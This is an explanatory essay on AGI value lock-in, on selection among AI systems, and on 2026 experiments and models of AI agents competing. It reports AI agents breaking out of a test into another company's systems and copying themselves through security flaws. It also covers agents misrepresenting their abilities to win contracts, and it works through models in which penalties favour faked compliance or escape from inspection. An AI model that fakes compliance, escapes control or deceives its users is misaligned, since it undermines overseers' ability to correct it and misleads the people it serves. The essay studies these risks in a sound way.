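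## The argument that AGI will let values be fixed

Every government so far has depended on people, who die, change their minds and raise children who disagree with them. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could end this dependence. They think an institution could then pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The goal could be to keep decisions democratic, enforce a ban on some weapon, or make sure everyone reveres a particular religion.

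The argument has four steps:

1. Store the goal exactly.
2. Build AI systems that pursue it.
3. Stop those systems from changing their goals as they learn.
4. Protect the institution from disasters and rivals.

Finnveden and colleagues claim only that all this is feasible. They mostly leave aside whether anyone would want to do it.

### Storing a goal exactly

A written constitution cannot cover every case, and later readers may interpret it differently. With AGI, people could store a whole mind instead, either a newly designed one or a copy of a human one, and ask it to judge cases that nobody foresaw.

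Stored data also decay. In the discussion below the essay, the economist Philip Trammell asked how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years. Finnveden started from an error rate for ordinary computer memory, at which each bit has about a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any given day. At that rate, a bit stored once has a 0.4% chance of going a billion years without an error.

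Suppose instead that the computer keeps several copies of each bit, and once a day resets them all to the majority value. An error then becomes permanent only if most of the copies flip on the same day. With an error rate of e, the daily probability of this is about 3e<sup>2</sup> for three copies and 10e<sup>3</sup> for five. Over a billion years, a petabyte would have about two million errors with three copies of each bit, but only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of even one error with five.

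An earthquake could still destroy the whole machine, so Finnveden added backups at five sites. If each site has a 0.1% chance of losing its data on any day, and the others replace the data within a day, the chance that all five ever lose their data on the same day is about 0.04%. In total, this takes 25 times the original storage.

These figures assume that somebody maintains the machines for a billion years and that the sites fail independently. A war or a fault in shared software could destroy all five sites at once. Storage is still probably the easiest part of the plan.

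Trammell then asked whether a civilisation that used 24/25 of its storage for backups would fall behind its competitors. Finnveden thought it would if it protected all its data this way, but not if it protected only a few crucial files, such as the minds of its main decision-makers. If those files took up a millionth of its storage, 24 extra copies of them would increase the storage it needed by only 0.0024%.

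### Keeping AI systems to their goal

Developers cannot yet reliably give an AI system the goal they intend. Finnveden and colleagues expect that developers could learn to do this with enough time and effort, for example by testing a system in many simulated emergencies and perhaps by reading its reasoning directly. If developers never solve this problem but keep building more powerful systems, Finnveden and colleagues expect AI systems with unintended goals to take control, so ordinary human politics might not continue in that case either.

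A system that starts with the right goal may still change as it learns. The institution could guard against this by restarting an original copy for each important decision. It could brief several copies differently and have them discuss the case, or let a majority decide.

A majority vote corrects only mistakes that the voters make separately. If five AI systems each have an independent 10% chance of misjudging a case, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. If all five share a flaw that misleads them in 10% of cases, the majority is wrong in 10% of cases too.

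The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a problem of this kind in the same discussion. He imagined a civilisation whose fixed goal is to produce as much happiness as possible. One of its AI systems finds an argument that a new design of mind would produce twice as much happiness from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but the civilisation's AI systems all accept it because they share a flaw in reasoning. They rebuild everything around the new design, although their stored goal has not changed.

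Finnveden replied that a very conservative institution could keep all its AI systems away from anything resembling philosophy, though this seemed to him a bad idea. Dai answered that the downsides of lock-in matter more than whether it is technically feasible. An institution that forbids its AI systems to follow certain arguments may also fall behind its rivals by missing discoveries that they make.

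### Protection from rivals

Natural disasters are another engineering problem. An asteroid or a huge eruption could block sunlight with dust for a few years, but an institution run by AI could survive on other sources of energy. It would have a few billion years to move into space before the Sun's expansion made the Earth uninhabitable.

The argument relies on a political assumption to deal with rivals. Finnveden and colleagues suppose that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up the institution, so it is already a singleton, or close to one. It could then build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered everyone else. These systems would watch for anyone making weapons of mass destruction, building a comparable power or leaving to settle space independently. The main rival the institution might not be able to stop is an alien civilisation that was already stronger.

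The first three steps could succeed completely without making the world's values stable. If several powers compete and none can stop the others, each may keep its own goal perfectly and still lose to a rival with a different one. Finnveden agreed in the discussion that such competition could prevent lock-in in practice. But he saw a real chance that one institution would dominate, that the powers would agree on a compromise, or that strong defences would make each of them secure.

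### A weaker claim

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that events in our lifetimes could easily go either way, and that their effects could last for a large part of civilisation's future and predictably make it better or worse. He does not insist that anything will become impossible to change. A ruler who could change course but never does would have much the same effect on the future.

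He expects the variance in how good the future might be to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. Most of the uncertainty would remain, because variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and cutting it by a third reduces the typical distance by only about 18%.

MacAskill describes four ways people might gain more control over the future. They could set up AI institutions, live indefinitely, choose the values of the beings they create, or alter their own minds. A religious zealot, for example, might make himself unable to doubt. If moral progress has depended partly on children rejecting their parents' views, designing each new generation could end that progress.

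He adds that three developments would reduce disruption. Once people have discovered nearly all the technology there is, new inventions will no longer upset the balance of power. If a few actors hold most of the world's power, they will face less competition. And if defence is much easier than attack, even weak groups can keep what they have.

A government that starts with temporary control might be able to extend it indefinitely. MacAskill imagines one that can secure its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the government has a 95% chance of surviving each term, it has a 60% chance of lasting ten terms, or 10,230 years, and a 25% chance of lasting 27 terms, or 1.3 billion years. If it faced a 5% risk of losing power every decade instead, its chance of lasting 10,230 years would be less than 1 in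 10<sup>22</sup>.

So the forecast depends on whether the yearly risk keeps falling as the terms get longer. MacAskill's historical examples show that rulers often try to entrench their values, but are much weaker evidence that they succeed. Mary I of England had Protestants burned at the stake, but her successor, Elizabeth I, outlawed the Catholic Mass a few years later.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), Hanson responded to an earlier version of the argument by pointing out that firms, cities and nations can in principle live forever, yet their values still change. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks immortality is enough to fix values. It is less effective against Finnveden and colleagues, because an institution could restart its original AI to ask what it meant, which a nation cannot do with its founders. But the institution would still have to apply old goals to a world that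 nobody anticipated when the goals were set, and this is where Dai's problem arises.

### Fixed values and unequal growth

In Lewontin's terms, exact copying makes heredity perfect, but lineages with different goals may still multiply at different rates. In Price's equation, the transmission term disappears and only selection is left:

ΔE(z) = Cov(w, z)

Exact copying of values makes a selection argument more reliable, as long as several value systems exist and their growth rates stay different. A firm's advantage may fade because its managers change their policies, but an AI lineage that never changes its goals could hold on much longer to an advantage that depends on them.

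Suppose two value systems each begin with half of the world's resources. Every AI system serves one of them and copies its goals perfectly. One group's resources grow by 2.0% a year and the other's by 2.1%. Each year, the odds in favour of the faster group multiply by 1.021/1.020, or about 1.00098. The shares are:

| Years | Slower group | Faster group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 27% | 73% |
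| 10,000 | 0.006% | 99.994% |

The values that direct the world's resources can change almost completely even if nobody's values change. So even if AI systems are guaranteed to keep their goals, those goals may not continue to influence how resources are used.

The last row is arithmetic rather than a realistic forecast. Growth of 2% a year for 10,000 years would multiply the economy by about 10<sup>86</sup>, and the observable universe has only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) assumes that our descendants will reach hard physical limits long before a million years have passed.

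Those limits could come quite early. According to *How to Make the Future Better*, the solar system offers about a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Energy use that grew by 2% a year would increase a billionfold in about 1,050 years. After that, growth would depend on reaching other stars, and since nothing travels faster than light, it could not stay exponential for long. If two groups started with equal shares and one grew 0.1 percentage points a year faster, it would hold roughly 73% by then, and the slower group would still hold 27%.

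### When resources are already divided

Suppose that, before any of this growth, the two groups divide the available stars equally and each can defend its half. Each half can support an economy a million times as large as the group's present one. The faster group reaches its limit after 665 years. At that point the slower group's economy is about half as large, so the faster group has 66% of the world's output. But the faster group can grow no further, so the slower one catches up 33 years later, and from then on each has half of the output.

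The difference in growth rates has no lasting effect here if the slower group can defend itself against a rival nearly twice its size during its weakest years. The original division determines the final shares, so this is a case of path dependence.

MacAskill thinks the early allocation of space matters because, if whoever reaches a star first keeps it, the groups that are most powerful when settlement begins could stay powerful indefinitely. Auctioning the stars would favour whoever was richest at the time. He thinks settlement could begin soon after AI starts to speed up technological progress. He estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output could supply enough energy to send small spacecraft to every star system in our galaxy, and to other galaxies too.

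An auction would also preserve the effects of any earlier selection. If the two groups in the example bid in proportion to their wealth, the faster-growing group would get 52% of the stars in an auction held after 100 years of growth, and 73% in one held after 1,000 years.

A group with secure borders can still lose its property by selling it. Suppose an impatient group sells 0.1% of its remaining stars each year to pay for present pleasures. It would still have 37% of them after 1,000 years, but only 0.005% after 10,000. Selection would then favour patience, as it does in Blume and Easley's markets. MacAskill expects the final allocation to depend heavily on the first one even with trade, which is plausible if owners sell little or a treaty limits sales.

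### Do values and competition come apart?

The growth rates in the example were taken as given, but the strategy-stealing assumption implies that they need not differ, since any group could copy the fastest way to grow. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that values might become stable without much effort if AI systems could pursue any goal efficiently and reliably, and were equally good at gaining resources whatever the goal was. A group's success would then not depend on its values, so knowing which groups were winning would reveal nothing about what they wanted.

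The argument depends on faithful delegation, which means that an AI system can build a more capable successor and be sure the successor shares its goals. Checking a successor's goals takes time. A group that wants particular values to prevail has to do it, but a group that is happy for any of its successors to hold power, whatever their values, can skip most of the checks. The owners of the Indian textile firms faced a similar choice. Those who trusted only male relatives to run a plant kept control, but their firms stayed small.

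Suppose a careful group and a careless group start with equal resources. Each new generation of AI makes its owners 1.5 times as productive. The careless group introduces one every 12 months and the careful group every 13, because it spends an extra month on checks. After 10 years, the careful group produces 42% of the total, and after 50 years, 17%.

People who expect competition to stop shaping values reply that checking will not always take so much effort. Working out how to pass on goals reliably may be difficult, but a civilisation has to do it only once. After that, an AI system that commands the energy of whole stars could check its successor many times over with a trivial fraction of its resources. If the extra month becomes unnecessary after 10 years, the careful group's share stays at 42% from then on, so selection has some effect, but only for a short time.

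The opposite view is that checking may always take a lot of effort, because the systems to be checked keep changing. A method that works for one AI design may fail for the next, and each new system may be harder to understand than the last. Groups that try untested designs might then keep gaining on groups that wait for proof. The disagreement depends largely on how much effort checking will take as AI improves, which no one knows.

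Carelessness also has to be inherited if selection is to favour it. A careless group might accidentally create a successor that cares a great deal about preserving its own goals, and that successor would then check all of its descendants. Suppose careless systems multiply 3% faster each generation, but 5% of their successors turn out careful and careful systems never become careless. The number of careless systems then changes, relative to careful ones that started out careful, by a factor of:

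1.03 × 0.95 = 0.98

At an accident rate of 5%, carelessness slowly disappears despite its advantages. If the rate is 1% instead, the factor is 1.02 and carelessness keeps spreading. Even where carelessness disappears, the goals that survive need not be ones anybody chose, since they may belong to whichever system first happened to protect its goals.

Finnveden also argued that stable goals could themselves be an advantage. An institution whose AI systems develop different goals may split into factions that a united enemy can defeat. If such splits are common, competition would favour careful copying of goals, even among groups that did not otherwise care what their successors valued.

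### Selection for expansionist values

If competition continues to determine which values spread, the values that gain most might be those that favour expansion. In *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (2023), Jim Buhler argues that, other things being equal, groups that want to spread through space will control more of it than groups with reservations about doing so. For example, a group that dislikes polluting space may settle fewer stars than one that values settlement for its own sake.

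Buhler considers this claim trivially true but is unsure how much it matters, since groups with other goals might also put expansion first. The effect also depends on technology. If the most advanced technology requires a step that some groups find unacceptable, such as creating suffering minds, those groups may fall behind permanently unless they can develop it another way.

A reader commenting on Buhler's essay suggested that even mildly expansionist civilisations might travel at nearly the speed of light, leaving the most expansionist ones little room to go faster. This would protect slower groups only if the speeds were extremely close. As the locust example showed, a 1% speed advantage can confine a slower group to a small part of the galaxy. With an advantage of one part in a million, two groups that started 10 light years apart would divide the galaxy almost as if their speeds were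 equal.

Another reader objected that selection needs many different competitors and a long time, and the contest to control AGI has neither. The people trying to control it seem more eager to expand than average, but not drastically, and governments could take over their projects. Suppose five developers have equal shares, one of them has expansionist values, and those values give it a 10% advantage in each generation of AI. If all five fix their values after five generations, its share will have risen only from 20% to 29%. With so few competitors, one lucky discovery could easily affect the outcome more than that advantage.

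Buhler replies that the important competition has not begun, because nobody is settling other stars yet. He imagines an AGI that stays under its creators' control without fixing their values. Some of the creators want to expand as fast as possible, and others want to expand only if it is safe. The cautious ones may fall behind, or join the faster project and lose influence whenever they slow it down. Over many generations of colonies, even a small advantage could determine which values spread.

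This reply requires values to stay open to change until the competition in space is well under way. If a single power fixes its values before then and controls its colonies, selection can act only between civilisations. Hanson expects any civilisation from Earth to meet expanding aliens in roughly a billion years.

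## Models and experiments with competing AI systems

Most arguments about selection after AGI concern systems that nobody has built. In 2026 researchers began to test parts of these arguments on existing AI agents and in mathematical models. Others disagreed about how close AI is to evolving by itself.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and AI researcher Steels warned that AI systems may soon undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction and decide what counts as success, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which systems compete in an open environment and human control weakens. They argue that selection in ecosystems reliably produces cheats and parasites, even among very simple programs.

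A press release on the paper, HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, adds that any imperfect control over reproduction selects for ways to escape it. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria in the same way. Suppose inspectors delete 50% of a program's unauthorised copies each week, but a variant avoids a tenth of these deletions. Then 55% of the variant's copies survive, compared with 50% of the others, an advantage of 10%. If the inspectors delete 99% instead, 10.9% of the variant's copies survive, compared with 1% of the others, so the variant's survival rate is almost eleven times as high.

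Strict control can still succeed, because selection for escape is dangerous only if something survives long enough to benefit from it. At a deletion rate of 99%, even the variant dies out unless each survivor makes more than nine copies a week.

Maarten Boudry, who had compared AI development to dog breeding in earlier work with Friederich, thought the warning overstated how close the danger is. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a Quillette article for general readers, he argues that whether evolving AI becomes selfish depends on which traits get rewarded and whether people decide what gets copied. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeding can go wrong too, because developers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, and tests may miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in 100,000 uses has about a 90% chance of not appearing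 in 10,000 tests, but it would happen about ten times a day in a product with a million daily uses.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replied that dog breeders also judged animals without understanding what went on inside them. But developers select AI systems for problem-solving ability, which weakens the comparison because a system that solves problems better may also be better at passing tests it should fail.

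Boudry also argues that a deployed language model cannot deceive anyone for its own benefit, because successfully deceiving people does not affect its propagation. This is true of a single conversation. But if a model that misleads customers sells better, and its developer trains the next model in the same way, the deception does affect later models.

Müller and colleagues argue that the danger is near, citing experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit request or by exploiting security flaws. They accept that evolution did not produce these abilities. Boudry's claim that AI systems have always been under "total domestication" is hard to maintain, since hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. But a breakout starts selection for escape only if the agents that escape leave more copies than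 those that stay. Both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest checking each deployed system for five properties:

- It can create new copies or instances without human help.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions.
- Something varies them, such as rewriting or further training.
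- Rewards, markets or other pressures favour some versions over others.
- It has access to outside resources, such as cloud computers.

### A market in which only the instructions evolve

The simulated markets described earlier had inheritance, variation and selection, but the researchers' program did the copying. Pilgrim and colleagues ran all twenty agents on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, so an agent could pass on only its instructions.

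Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500, so an agent had to get 80% of its sums right to break even. At the starting accuracy of 37%, an average agent would lose 215 units a round and go bankrupt in about five rounds. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing but each token cost 1 unit, so an agent broke even at 100 tokens per answer.

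The researchers never told the agents the payment rules or whether their answers were right, and the agents had no memory of earlier rounds. Strategic behavior by the agents therefore cannot explain why average accuracy ended at 94% in the accuracy market and 10% in the token market. By the end, instructions in the accuracy market included "Double-check your calculations", while one agent in the token market had the instruction "You are a silent calculator".

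Agents in the token market were still using 160 tokens on average in the last round, so the average agent was losing 60 units a round. Selection had mostly replaced agents that lost money quickly with agents that lost it more slowly. In eight of the token market's ten runs, all the final agents descended from one of the twenty founders. In the accuracy market, an average of five founders still had descendants.

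### What the neutral control shows

In the neutral version, which had no money, the researchers replaced two random agents each round with reworded copies of other random agents. Because both choices were random, the selection term in Price's equation is zero on average, so the rise in accuracy from 38% to 67% must have come from biased rewording or from chance.

If rewording had no bias, a change at least this consistent across the ten runs would occur by chance about 4% of the time. But the researchers did twelve tests, which made it more likely that at least one would show a striking result by chance. After they corrected for this, the figure was 12%, too high for them to call the rise significant.

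Even if the bias is real, it probably explains only a small part of the rise in the accuracy market. That market replaced 0.74 agents a round, compared with two in the neutral version, so its instructions were reworded much less. If the effect is proportional to the number of replacements, rewording accounts for about 11 points of the 57-point rise. The token market replaced agents about as often as the neutral version, and the bias would have pushed its accuracy up. Its accuracy instead fell to 10%, which is better evidence for selection than the rise in the accuracy market.

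Pilgrim and colleagues could not attribute every change to selection. Token use in the accuracy market rose from 312 to 443, but it also reached 383 in the neutral version, and the difference was not significant.

An earlier experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had no neutral control. Their agents played a game in which they could give resources to one another, and in each generation the better-performing half survived and advised newcomers. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, cooperation increased among agents that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those that used GPT-4o. The selection rule was the same for both, so the model clearly matters, but the difference could come from the advice rather than from who survived.

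The markets show what can happen when owners copy whatever is profitable and check nothing else. A real developer would probably notice a calculator that gets nine sums out of ten wrong, and would not build the next version from it. The developer would find it much harder to notice a research assistant that skips half its reading if its reports still look complete. The experiment does not show how often developers would miss such a fault. It also left the model unchanged, so it provides little evidence about how selection would affect the goals a model acquires in training.

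### Helping people as insurance

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models what happens when people can respond to what agents do for them, unlike the customers in the markets described above.

In the model, an AI lineage consists of many copies that share the same software and infrastructure. Each generation is one cycle of training and deployment. A fraction f of the copies help people, while the rest use all their resources to make more copies. In a normal generation, an unhelpful copy leaves m copies and a helpful one leaves m(1 − c), where c is the fraction by which helping reduces the number of copies it leaves.

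With probability p, a failure such as a fault in the shared software hits the whole lineage at once, and the copies need restoring. People restore a helpful copy with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they target their help. Each copy that people restore leaves h<sub>H</sub> copies, and the lineage's own repair systems add h<sub>A</sub> more for every copy, helpful or not.

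Suppose copies normally double, helping costs 10%, and people restore all the helpful copies and no others. The lineage cannot repair itself. After 19 normal generations and one failure, a single copy has the following number of descendants:

| Share of copies that help | Descendants |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Half | about 99,000 |
| All | about 71,000 |

Helping slows growth in normal times but prevents extinction when the failure comes. The best share balances the two, by the same mathematics of compound growth as the Kelly rule. If s is more than one half, the share that grows fastest in the long run is:

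f* = p/c − (1 − p) × (1 − s + h<sub>A</sub>/h<sub>H</sub>) / (2s − 1)

A negative result means no copies help, and a result above 1 means all do. The first term, p/c, is the value of helping as insurance. The amount subtracted is larger when people restore unhelpful copies by mistake, or when the lineage can repair itself. With the numbers above and a 5% risk of failure, f* is 0.05/0.10, or one half.

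If people restore copies at random, selection favours AI systems that don't help at all. Helpful AI might still make people richer and better able to support AI systems, but every lineage would share that benefit, while only the helpful ones would give something up to provide it.

People can also reward helpful copies in normal times. If the reward is a fraction B of a copy's normal growth, selection favours a lineage in which every copy helps, provided that (2s − 1) × B is at least c. With 90% accuracy (s = 0.9), and if helping reduces a copy's growth by 10% (c = 0.1), the reward has to be at least 12.5% of normal growth.

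### Two thresholds

Without such rewards, selection favours some helping only if people target accurately enough and the lineage cannot repair itself too well. If helping costs 10%, the limits are:

| Risk of failure per generation | Lowest accuracy, with no self-repair | Highest self-repair relative to human repair, with perfect accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74% | 53% |
| 2% | 86% | 20% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 5% |

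Making AI systems more reliable therefore weakens this reason to help people, because insurance is worth less when failures are rare.

Lo and Zhao also show how selection can undermine both conditions. A lineage can invest in its own backups. In the example, each unit of growth given up to help people yields 10 units of recovery after a failure. If a unit given up for backups yields 11, the best lineage stops helping people completely.

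A lineage can also stop depending on people without better backups. Suppose people can do only a fixed amount of repair work, and the lineage's own repair work per copy starts at 5% of what people provide. If the number of copies grows elevenfold, people can do only an eleventh as much for each, so self-repair rises to 55% of what people provide, above the 53% limit.

Accurate targeting may decline because checking AI systems takes effort, while everyone benefits from the helpfulness that accurate targeting encourages. If some people target perfectly and everyone else restores copies at random, at least 49% of people must check to reach 74% accuracy. Lo and Zhao treat the willingness to check as a heritable human trait, which would change over many generations. In practice, people could stop checking within months, and they would have the same incentive to leave the work to others.

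Even when selection favours some helping, that help may not be enough to sustain the human population. In one set of simulations, AI could grow without people, and a larger human population could do more repair work, which increased the benefit to AI lineages of helping. Humans came out ahead within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 runs. The runs had the same starting conditions and differed only in when failures occurred. Early failures slowed AI growth and gave the human population more time to grow.

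In this model, AI lineages with no ability to repair themselves cannot drive humans extinct, because each failure destroys more of the AI population as people become fewer.

### When penalties favour faking

People can also restrict the spread of AI systems that they judge unhelpful. Lo and Zhao give an example in which real compliance costs a system 10% of its growth, faking it costs 15%, and escaping control costs 20%. Inspectors misjudge 10% of the systems that neither fake nor escape. Relative to a system with no costs or penalties, the growth factors are:

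| Penalty | Ignores the rules | Complies | Fakes compliance | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

A small penalty favors systems that ignore the rules, and a very large one favors systems that fake compliance, because honest systems sometimes get punished by mistake. Compliance does best only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. This supports the warning that imperfect control can select for evasion. But if faking carried a disadvantage of more than 19%, compliance would beat both faking and escape even at the maximum penalty. Tests that are harder to fool would therefore let people use strong penalties safely.

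### How slowly the mixture changes

The thresholds describe which lineage wins eventually, and an appendix asks how long this takes. If the best lineage starts with z copies for every copy of a rival, where z is less than 1, the expected number of generations until it catches up is at least:

ln(1/z) / (difference in average logarithmic growth)

In the insurance example, the half-helpful lineage's average log growth rate is about 0.0167 a generation higher than the fully helpful one's. If the half-helpful lineage starts with one copy for every 1,000 of its rival's, it takes at least 413 generations on average to catch up. Lo and Zhao assume that a generation lasts between three months and a year, so catching up takes about 100 to 400 years.

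In another simulation, people stop restricting AI systems after a period of control. Over the next 50 AI generations, roughly one human generation, the average share of helpful copies stayed at 87% or more in all three cases tested. In the long run, it fell to between 20% and 48%. People who saw AI systems still behaving well decades after control ended could therefore be badly wrong about what would follow.

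Selection works much faster if helping brings no advantage. If helping reduces reproduction by 5% per generation and people restore copies at random, a fully helpful lineage shrinks to about 8% of its original size relative to an unhelpful one in 50 generations.

A developer does not have to wait for selection, because it can retrain a whole lineage in one cycle and make it more or less helpful. The model therefore fits the present world less well than one in which people no longer choose the successors. Today, the company that owns a failed system usually decides whether to restore it, and may care more about revenue than about whether the system benefits the public. Lo and Zhao say the quantities in the model are hard to estimate, and they present the thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts.

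### Deception without selection

AI agents can also change their behaviour without any of them failing or making copies of itself. In a 2026 experiment that Pilgrim and colleagues describe, Zonghao Ying and others let agents bid for contracts and rewrite their own instructions. The agents began to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so.

In Price's equation, this is transmission without selection. If every agent stays and none makes copies, they all have the same fitness, w, so the covariance term is zero and the whole change comes from agents altering their behaviour.

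If agents also copy one another, imitation can spread cheating as well as the good practices Alchian had in mind, so a market that punishes cheats may not eliminate cheating. Suppose the market removes 10% of cheats each round, but every ten that remain lead two honest agents to start cheating. The number of cheats then grows by 8% each round (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08), even though cheats fail more often than honest agents.

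A developer who tests agents only before they start competing could miss deception the agents learn later. That deception might not reach the next version, because a habit an agent picks up during a task can disappear when the task ends unless shared notes, stored memories or the next model's training data preserve it. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to record how prompts, memories and tools pass from one version to the next. These records could help developers find where such a habit began.
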